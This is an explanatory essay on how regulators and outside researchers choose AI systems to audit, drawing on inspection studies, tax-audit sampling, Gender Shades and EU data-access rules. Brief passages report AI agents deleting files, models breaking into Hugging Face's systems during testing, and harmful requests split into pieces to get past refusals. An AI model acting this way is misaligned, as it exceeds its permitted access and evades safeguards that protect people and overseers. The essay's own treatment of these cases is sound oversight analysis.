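The plants in the treatment group were inspected twice as often but complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator picks its targets. They found that half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced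 pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

The threefold figure depends on the model, but the experiment itself supports the direction of the effect. The regulator did this well with poor information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

One plant's record, reproduced in the supplement, shows why *r* belongs in the formula. The regulator inspected the plant in September 2008 and in January 2009 ordered it to close. The plant installed new equipment, but in May, after two more inspections, the regulator again ordered it to close. The regulator revoked that order in June, after the plant changed its production process. An inspection without this follow-up might have prevented very little pollution.

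The Gujarat result is a reason not to replace experienced inspectors with a lottery. It applies to AI only where a regulator has comparable experience, and most have little. A plant that violated its limits last year may well do so again, but a developer may have replaced its model since the last audit. The Gujarat study measured pollution, so it cannot show whether inspectors treated similar plants fairly. Kang and Silveira (2018) likewise found value in regulators' knowledge of individual polluters in California. They estimated that a uniform policy would increase violations of water quality rules, but they studied discretion over penalties, not over whom to inspect.

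### Where an inspection prevents the most harm

Better targeting is of little use if audits change nothing. The best evidence that inspections can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and injury costs fell by 26 percent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

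The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year and listed about 3,500 with the highest injury rates, followed by a second list of about 7,000. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked a random subset. The researchers could therefore compare workplaces that differed only by chance.

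*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each OSHA inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. It used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had targeted the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most. Targeting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many. Either method would have produced up to $850 million in social value over the decade.

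The size of the basic effect is less certain than these figures suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, emphasises the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. That analysis showed a 3 to 4 percent reduction in injuries, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over about four years, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate is conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery, which narrows the gap between the groups.

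Inspections look worthwhile even on the lower figure of 0.8 injuries averted. OSHA spent about $3,400 on each inspection, and the online appendix puts the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so the averted injuries would be worth roughly $43,000. This leaves out what employers spent on improvements, but the margin is large.

Ranking by predicted injuries uses *p* × *h*, while ranking by averted injuries also uses *r*. Estimating *r* is much harder, since it takes something like OSHA's lottery to show what inspections change. The simpler ranking did nearly as well, which is good news for AI regulators. But *r* may vary more among AI systems than among factories. A city that finds a fault in its benefits software can switch it off the same day, but a developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so an audit may prevent little of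 the harm even if it finds a grave fault.

AI auditors probably can't expect a gain as large as OSHA's. Employers must keep a log of every work-related injury, and the researchers could predict later injuries from several years of these logs and each site's size, industry and inspection history. Their models accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in injuries between workplaces. No comparable record exists for AI, and laws that require reports of only the most serious incidents will not create one. An employment regulator could build a closer equivalent by collecting the same few figures each year, such as rejection rates by group and the number of decisions reversed on appeal, from every company that uses a hiring tool.

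Even where past records exist, they can mislead. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, points out that a workplace with many injuries in earlier years may not be the most dangerous one today. The paper also acknowledges that opaque prediction methods raise concerns about transparency and fairness.

### Finding faults and measuring them with the same audits

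The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate audits to find faults and to estimate how common they are. It examines about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. For its ordinary audits, it favours returns with a high risk score. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could do both.

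Researchers have treated the choice of which tax returns to audit as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who can learn what a machine pays only by playing it has to divide their time between machines that have paid well and machines they haven't tried. Similarly, a tax authority can learn what is missing from a return only by auditing it.

The researchers replayed this choice on random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. Each year a selection method could pick 600 returns out of more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each. Audit results became available only after a year, as is common in practice. They ran each method on 20 different subsets of the data.

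| Selection method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

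The third and fourth columns describe the estimate of average under-reporting in the whole population. The average error is how far the estimates were from the true value, averaged over the 20 runs, and the spread is how much they varied from run to run. An audit "changed little" if it altered the tax due by less than $200.

Always picking the returns with the highest predicted amounts found more than three times as much tax as random selection, but it gave a distorted estimate for the population because the estimate came from a model trained mostly on the returns it had selected, which were not typical. Adding even a small random sample cut the error by more than half and reduced revenue only slightly. The revenue differences among the last three methods in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

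Adaptive bin sampling is the researchers' own method. It groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups, while giving every return a known chance of selection. To estimate the population average, it divides each result by the chance that the method would pick that return:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*x* / π)

Here *N* is the number of returns in the population, *x* is the unreported tax on an audited return, π is that return's chance of selection, and the sum covers all audited returns. (The full method also weights returns so that they represent all taxpayers.) A return with a 50 percent chance of selection counts twice, and one with a 2 percent chance counts 50 times. This removes the bias, but an unexpectedly large amount of unreported tax on a single return in a low-risk group can change the estimate a great deal, which is why the spread in the table is so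 wide.

Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses. They cite US government guidelines from 2018 that asked agencies to estimate improper payments to within 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, though later guidelines allow more discretion. To meet the 2018 standard when estimating a 5 percent fault rate among 200 AI systems, a regulator would have to audit about 100 randomly chosen systems.

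The approach therefore suits large collections of fairly similar systems, such as the tools in a government inventory or employers' screening software. It also requires results on a common scale. Tax auditors can express every finding in dollars, whereas an AI auditor may have to compare a privacy breach in one system with unequal error rates in another. Sampling has little purpose for the few companies that train frontier models, since a regulator can audit them all.

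### What the score is meant to find

A regulator has to decide which failures count before it can build a risk score. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on that decision. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though the IRS neither asks taxpayers about race nor uses race to select returns.

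Tax records do not include race, so the researchers inferred audit rates by race with statistical methods. They had access to 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. An important source of the disparity was the auditing of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity to a policy decision to prioritize overclaiming of such credits over other kinds of under-reporting.

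In a simulation, the IRS audited the same number of people claiming the credit but instead selected them to find the largest total of unreported tax. A smaller share of the people audited were Black, and the audits detected more non-compliance. More of the audits concerned business income, and each cost more.

In a 2023 working paper, Elzayn and colleagues identified minimising the share of audits that find nothing as another goal that tends to increase the disparity. Though it sounds efficient, this goal rewards an agency for pursuing errors that are easy to confirm, however small.

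A regulator of AI could make the same mistake. If it judged its auditors by how often they found a breach, they would have a reason to pick small vendors with incomplete paperwork over a large developer whose faults would take months to uncover. Dividing by *c* in the ranking formula also favours cheap audits, and the ranking is right only if *h* reflects how much more harm a major system could do. The racial disparity might not recur, since the targets would be companies and agencies instead of individuals. But some groups could still receive less protection if the score gave little weight to the systems that affect them.

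### Whether the threat of an audit changes behaviour

So far, the calculations count only the harm that an audit prevents at the system examined. Audits could prevent much more if companies fixed their systems in advance to avoid a penalty. A company that thinks only about money will do this if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *k*

where *a* is the yearly chance of an audit, *d* is the share of faults that an audit detects, *F* is the penalty and *k* is the yearly cost of the fix. If the fix costs $1 million, the penalty is $10 million and an audit detects half of faults, *a* must exceed 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20 percent.

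If a regulator audits 10 of 200 systems at random each year, each company faces a 5 percent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $250,000. To make the fix worthwhile, the regulator would need more than 40 audits a year or a penalty above $40 million. Fewer audits or a smaller penalty would be enough if a single fix lasts for several years. At the original audit rate, the chance that an audit detects the fault within five years is about 12 percent, so the expected penalty is about $1.2 million, which exceeds the cost of the fix.

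Risk-based selection concentrates this threat on the companies with the highest scores. Suppose the regulator picks eight companies by score and two at random. A company that knows it is among the top eight expects to lose $5 million if it doesn't fix the fault. A company among the other 192 faces a 1 percent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of about $52,000, so it has almost no financial reason to fix it. If companies can guess their scores, better targeting therefore weakens deterrence for those outside the top group.

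The OSHA programme offers a rare test of whether such threats work. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for the first list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected in that year or the next than those just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, Johnson and colleagues found that those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below, so the higher risk of inspection had apparently not made them safer.

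This result is a reason not to count on deterrence, but it may have arisen because managers did not know about the risk of inspection. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. Frontier developers follow regulation closely and would know if the law made an audit certain, so they would probably respond more. No field study has yet measured whether they do.

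### Where to draw the line for universal audits

Universal selection audits every system above a threshold and none below it, so its effect depends heavily on what the threshold measures. For frontier AI, the main candidates are the model's capability, the computing power used to train it, and the developer's revenue or spending.

Brundage and colleagues favour a capability threshold, at least for research and policy discussion. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition that covers only models. A capability threshold is based on what a system can do, of which computing power and money are only indirect signs.

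But the indirect signs are easier to administer and explain, and companies can predict whether a rule based on them will apply. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly why regulators use them more often. A developer can usually estimate how much computing power it will use to train a model before it starts, but it learns the model's benchmark scores only afterwards. Someone also has to run those tests honestly to determine whether the audit requirement applies.

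An indirect measure of a model's capability can become unreliable. Early rules for frontier AI relied on the computing power used for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training a language model. Developers have since gained more from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, and from giving models more computing power while they answer. A threshold that counts only pre-training could therefore exempt a more capable model and include a weaker one. Counting all training would cover reinforcement learning too, but the computing power used while answering depends on how customers run the model, so it is hard to attribute to the model.

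A revenue threshold concentrates audits on companies that can afford them. It would miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and also a well-funded laboratory that uses a powerful model internally and sells nothing. A spending threshold would cover the laboratory but still miss a developer that achieved the same capability cheaply.

Capability thresholds also have problems, as Brundage and colleagues concede about their own definition. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to this year's, and very few systems would qualify as frontier AI. If it accelerated, many more would. Benchmarks of general ability can also miss a model that is dangerous in one field but performs poorly at everything else, such as one trained on biological data. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, and requiring an audit of any system that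 meets at least one of them.

Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold. Johnson and colleagues found mildly reassuring evidence from OSHA, where workplaces did not cluster just under the cutoffs for reported injury rates. They attribute this partly to the cutoffs being hard to predict, and to OSHA checking a random sample of employers' logs, which made injuries hard to misreport. A computing-power threshold written into law is public and may stay the same for years, which helps companies plan but also makes the rule easier to avoid. This is a reason to check the figures of developers who say they are slightly below the threshold.

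Any threshold will produce errors in both directions. Brundage and colleagues distinguish false positives, where an audit is unduly burdensome for the actual risk, from false negatives, where a dangerous system gets too little scrutiny. A low threshold could lead a start-up to abandon a product because it cannot afford even a basic audit. It could also create more demand than competent auditors can meet, and encourage firms to produce cheap, superficial audits. A high threshold might create too little demand for an audit profession to develop.

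Setting the threshold fairly low and letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions can reduce both errors. This restores some of the discretion that worked well in Gujarat, but that discretion still depends on what officials know. Brundage and colleagues think it is more important for the law to allow the threshold to change than for the initial threshold to be exactly right. They also note that the burden of an audit depends on the standards the auditor applies as well as on who must undergo one, so a start-up might manage a short list of requirements but not a long one.

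## Outside researchers who choose their own targets

A regulator can usually compel the company it audits to cooperate, but academics, journalists and campaign groups cannot. They mostly work without a commission and choose their own targets, and their reasons for choosing them have shaped which faults in AI systems the public has heard about.

### How outsiders pick a target

An outsider can test only what the public can use, buy or download. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed the work of academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments. They describe researchers who examined a public substitute when the real system was closed. For example, one audit of the exam-surveillance company Proctorio tested the open-source vision software that its product uses. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers study open datasets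 and try to generalise from them.

Many audits begin with a suspected harm. The news organisations ProPublica and The Markup take tips from the public, and law firms usually act on complaints. But outsiders get little help with finding harms or choosing targets. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI. Fewer than 50 of the tools help auditors discover harms or find targets, while more than 180 help them set or manage standards.

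Campaign groups and law firms often look for targets that a court can act on. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. Public agencies are also easier targets for legal action because freedom-of-information laws oblige them to hand over records, which private companies mostly don't have to do.

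Academics also need to publish, and novel findings are easier to publish. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues warn that academically novel questions may not be the ones that matter most to affected communities. A researcher who shows that a known fault persists in a fifth product may have trouble publishing the result, though it would be useful to that product's customers. Auditors have a practical reason to target famous companies, because these attract more press interest and publicity is often an auditor's only means of pressure.

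### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in the field, shows all of these influences. It tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM because both had invested heavily in AI, held a large share of the market and offered public demonstrations. They could not include Google because it offered no public gender classifier at the time. They added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each worked better on their home populations.

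Existing tests were poorly suited to finding what Buolamwini and Gebru found. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left demographic differences out of its regular facial recognition tests. It did consider ethnicity in a 2015 study of gender classification, but it used country of origin as a stand-in, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that none of the ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. That year NIST also released a set of test faces meant to be geographically diverse, but only 4.4 percent of the people in it were darker-skinned women.

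Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. The portraits were easy for the software to classify because people faced the camera in fairly even light. The three products misclassified between 6 and 12 percent of all faces, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

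The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
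|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

For lighter-skinned men, every product's error rate was below 1 percent in both tests.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Neither had a score from 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly as the companies in the first audit, but from a worse start. Kairos is also a small company and may have had fewer engineers to spare. The companies in the first audit improved most on darker-skinned women, which would be expected if the audit caused the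 gains, but they had almost no errors on lighter-skinned men left to remove.

Other evidence makes it likely that the audit caused much of the improvement. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so within about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0 percent that the outside researchers measured, because it counted only guesses with a confidence score above 99 percent.

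Amazon's results also improved after the follow-up audit named it. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, by which time Amazon had released a new version. Amazon's gap in gender accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.5 percentage points. Microsoft's was 0.25, equivalent to one photograph out of the 400 in each group. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon's 2018 and 2019 results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier test used parliamentary portraits, but the change of photographs is unlikely to explain a fall from 31 points to less than one.

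When the same software guessed people's ages, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the task that someone has publicly tested. The age results fit this but can't prove it, because there was no earlier measurement and Clarifai's age gap was smaller, at 11 points.

Gender classification may also not have been worth auditing. Software that sorts everyone into male and female misdescribes some transgender and non-binary people, even if its error rates are equal across skin types. *Saving Face* warns that auditing a harmful task can make it seem normal. An outsider who picks a target because it is easy to measure may help a company improve a product that some of the affected people would prefer it to withdraw.

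### Facial recognition testing now

NIST's 2019 study covered 189 algorithms and found demographic differences in most of them. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency now publishes these differences for each algorithm that developers submit to its one-to-one matching test. In this test, software decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST last updated the tables in March 2025. For false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for one, it compares 50 groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, and reports the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest.

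NIST separates false matches from missed matches because the causes differ. Missed matches are largely due to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or pictures of very tall travellers taken without adjusting the camera. False matches vary between groups even when the pictures are good, which can happen when the training data has too few faces from some groups.

The differences grow when software searches a large collection. Suppose police compare one photograph with photographs of 100,000 people of the same sex, age group and region as the person in it. NIST's table uses a setting that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. At that setting, software that compares one pair at a time would return an average of 3 wrong people for a group with the overall rate and 30 for a group with ten times that rate. A stricter setting would lower both numbers.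 Some search software works differently, and NIST has to test it separately.

The technology has improved a great deal. Grother's slides on NIST's test programmes chart algorithms that one Denver company submitted between 2017 and 2026 and describe "broad durable gains". They also warn about customers who keep using old versions, because a test of the newest algorithm would not reveal the errors those versions make.

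Serious mistakes involving facial recognition continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving a facial recognition error as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but so might an officer checking the footage, a step that an audit of the software alone would not examine.

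### What gets audited and what gets missed

Jack Bandy's 2021 review of 62 academic audits shows where outside researchers concentrate. *Addressing the regulatory gap* reports that Bandy found a central focus on racial discrimination and a lack of Twitter audits, even though Twitter was the most researched social media platform because its data used to be openly accessible. Easy access evidently leads to a lot of research, but much of it doesn't test anything against an expectation.

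Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. The audits of particular products and models covered social media platforms, public services, search engines, and large language and vision models. About a third of their abstracts mentioned "bias", and only 14 percent mentioned "accountability". Very few of the 341 papers examined the whole setting in which a system operates, including the people it affects.

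Auditors outside academia choose different targets. Campaign groups examine surveillance technology more than any other auditors do, and two of the six organisations in the review concentrate on migration, studying tools such as border drones and lie detectors. If only academics audited AI, far fewer people would study how it affects refugees at borders. Journalists mostly investigate large technology companies and public services.

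Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák systematically reviewed audits of online platforms and found that they focus heavily on Western countries, above all the United States, and on data in English. The audits also cover a narrow set of group characteristics, often in simplified form. Studies of auditing itself have a similar slant. Of the 27 interviews by Ojewale and colleagues, 22 were with people in North America and five were with people in Europe. A fault that appears only when a product is used in Amharic or Bengali could therefore last for years without any outside auditor looking for it.

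### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits have had the most impact. Journalists' investigations led to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and contributed to a US settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements. The British legal non-profit Foxglove helped to end the use of one algorithm that set A-level grades and another that sorted visa applications. Among academic audits, one of the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images led to the dataset's withdrawal, and Gender Shades led to better products and gave critics of police facial recognition evidence to cite. In June 2020, during protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon paused sales to police, but the audit's effect on these decisions can't be separated from that of the protests.

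The ranking of journalists above academics is less well supported than the individual cases. The review collected hundreds of academic papers, including obscure ones, but examined only two of the most prominent news outlets, which are prominent partly because their investigations had results. A fair comparison would also include little-known newspaper investigations.

Its explanation of why some audits succeed is more persuasive. Audits with consequences tend to name a specific target, make a specific demand and reach someone who can act on it, such as a court or a regulator. Raji and Buolamwini add that when an audit names several competitors together, a response from one puts pressure on the others to respond. These conditions favour targets with a recognisable name and a clear fault. Harm that arises from the way several vendors' systems interact is harder to attribute to anyone.

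### Legal risk and safe harbours

Companies can also influence the choice of target by threatening outsiders. *Outsider Oversight* gives several examples. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it.

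One source of legal risk in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Auditors often collect data with automated programs or create test accounts, which many websites' terms of service forbid, and they feared that breaking those terms could be a crime. The academic Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin joined an ACLU campaign against this use of the law. The Supreme Court reduced the risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by reading the law more narrowly. A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their account.

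Gender Shades avoided much of this risk by using the products as any paying developer would. That approach works for software sold through a programming interface, but not for a system that an employer or a police force runs privately. It can also become expensive. One practitioner told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for interfaces that auditors relied on, and called Twitter's prices "astronomical".

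A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Companies could make this voluntary promise quickly, but those with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. Raji and colleagues would instead tie protection from liability to professional standards. Auditors could lose their credentials for selling a target's information to a competitor, using the data for other purposes or neglecting security.

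### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report faults. Twitter ran one in 2021 for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Twitter chose the system, so the bounty could only direct outsiders towards faults the company was prepared to hear about. Raji and colleagues propose bounties in which a regulator would choose the system, guided by repeated complaints.

This would combine the regulator's knowledge of complaints with the outsiders' variety of methods. But the prize would still favour faults that one person can demonstrate quickly. Showing that a tool rejects disabled applicants more often may take months of interviews and records requests. Few people will do that work for an uncertain reward, so a contract with a guaranteed fee would suit it better.

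### Vetted access and who should get it

The European Union has gone furthest in giving outsiders a right to data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can require a very large platform or search engine to give vetted researchers access to non-public data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and they must publish the results free of charge.

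The right changes which targets are practical, since a researcher can now ask about a platform's internal records as well as what users can see. It also directs attention to the risks and platforms the Act covers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that the AI Act gives researchers no equivalent access, so someone who suspects a fault in a credit-scoring system still has to study it from outside.

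A separate provision of Article 40 gives a wider range of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* recommends making non-public data available to campaign groups and investigative journalists too. Some non-profits that do scientific research can already qualify as research organisations, but a newspaper normally cannot. One reason to admit more kinds of auditor is the evidence that different groups look for different harms. An auditor's profession is also a poor guide to competence. Birhane and colleagues found that audits by the news outlet The Markup were often more thorough and easier to reproduce than some academic studies.

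The main argument for restricting access is that it protects the people in the data. A platform's records can reveal someone's politics, health or sexuality, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. Even efforts to correct bias can violate privacy. IBM built a more diverse facial recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to that use. *Saving Face* adds that such violations often fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, because researchers who want a balanced sample have to seek out more data from those groups.

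Vetting also has drawbacks for auditors. Some practitioners interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues worried that applying for access reveals what they are looking for and gives the company time to prepare. Partly for this reason, several journalists preferred to collect data independently, and one said that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the view from inside is so limited. Auditors who test from outside therefore still need legal protection, even if they have a right to privileged data.

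The privacy argument supports checking how an auditor will store and use personal data, but not restricting applications to academics. A regulator could let anyone test public features under a safe harbour and reserve sensitive records for applicants who pass a security review, whatever their profession. A newspaper with a secure data room could then get access that a university laboratory without one would be denied.

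## What an audit's scope has to settle

Choosing an audit target leaves open what the auditor will examine. An auditor sent to a hospital that uses AI could test a single model, watch how nurses use it or review how the hospital buys software, and each could lead to a different conclusion. The scope therefore has to specify what is being audited, the version of the system, and the risks and period the audit covers. It also has to state the criteria, how large a fault must be to count, what the auditor will sample and how much confidence the conclusion should give.

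### Governance, model and application audits

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can end up in many products its developer did not foresee. Mökander and colleagues (2023) therefore propose three linked audits in *Auditing large language models*.

A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews its procedures and quality controls, identifies who is responsible if something fails, and documents how the model was developed. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. An application audit examines one product built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer allows, and assesses how the product affects people before and after launch.

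Model audits are the hardest to scope, because a model with no particular use has no obvious standard to meet. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing characteristics that are linked to a social or ethical risk, that carry over predictably into products, and that existing tools can measure. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data. Even these tests provide little information about specialised uses. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for instance, gives a percentage score based on 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model that scores well may still be unreliable in any one field.

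Discrimination is hard to assess in a model audit. The auditor can look for bias in the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A model that guesses people's ages from their writing may be harmless in a poetry app and unlawful in a hiring tool. Mökander and colleagues therefore leave most of this question to application audits.

The three audits depend on each other. The model auditor reports the model's known limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product accounts for them. Records of how the product behaves go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to act on them. Different firms can do the three audits, since reviewing management and testing a model take different skills.

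Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer, but would use application audits more selectively. They leave out governance audits of the organisations that build on the models, because there are so many such organisations. Leaving these audits out makes sense for a small app maker, but less so for a hospital or a bank, where internal procedures can determine whether a tool is safe.

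Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a framework that covers the people who introduce and use a system and those it affects, as well as its developers. It grades the process and the outcome separately, so a careful team can still get a low mark for a tool that works badly. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. They interviewed 11 leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, but nobody who represented the affected communities, so the trial can't show whether the framework finds harms that only those communities would notice.

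### Which risks an audit of a frontier developer covers

For the developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose four risk categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files. This category includes loss of human control over a system.
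- Information security failures, such as the theft of model weights or customer data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The categories covered everything except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. The check is useful, but a database of incidents is unlikely to record harms that build up slowly. Their design leaves out several of these, including the gradual loss of human skills and wider economic change. Discrimination by a product built on the model also fits only loosely into the four categories.

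The choice of criteria can further narrow the risks an audit covers. By their reckoning, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover emergent social phenomena, and the European code of practice for general-purpose models covers them only in part. An auditor who checked a developer only against the two state laws could therefore give it a clean report without looking at whether its chatbot encourages self-harm.

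### Judging a company by one of its parts

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, which they divide into digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Digital systems include models the company uses only internally. Hardware matters partly because records of its use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Governance includes who can approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff cut corners.

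The purpose is to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which someone draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from an accurate finding about one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen.

First, a developer usually runs many models at once, and the auditor may examine the best-behaved one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into some of Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own testing, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered that testing.

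Second, the company may change the system around a model without changing the model. A new tool, a looser content filter or different standing instructions can alter how the system behaves. An auditor who tested last month's set-up may have tested a version that customers no longer use.

Third, safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse a harmful request in a single chat but carry it out in pieces when software links many steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.

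Fourth, a company may protect its public product well but its internal computers badly. A thief who copies the model's weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

They do not measure how often audits go wrong in these ways, and examining the whole company is expensive. They accept that individual audits may be narrower, as long as the auditor states what would have to be true for the finding to apply to the rest of the company. For example, an auditor who tests one chatbot could write that the result applies to the company's other products only if they use the same filters.

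### Turning a mandate into a question

Auditors who take a wide view of the company still need answerable questions. Raji and colleagues warn that auditors with vague mandates produce results that are hard to understand or enforce. An auditor who is asked "Is there bias?", for example, has to decide which groups to compare, in which decisions, and how large a difference is too large. Raji and colleagues suggest starting from existing law, such as by asking whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination.

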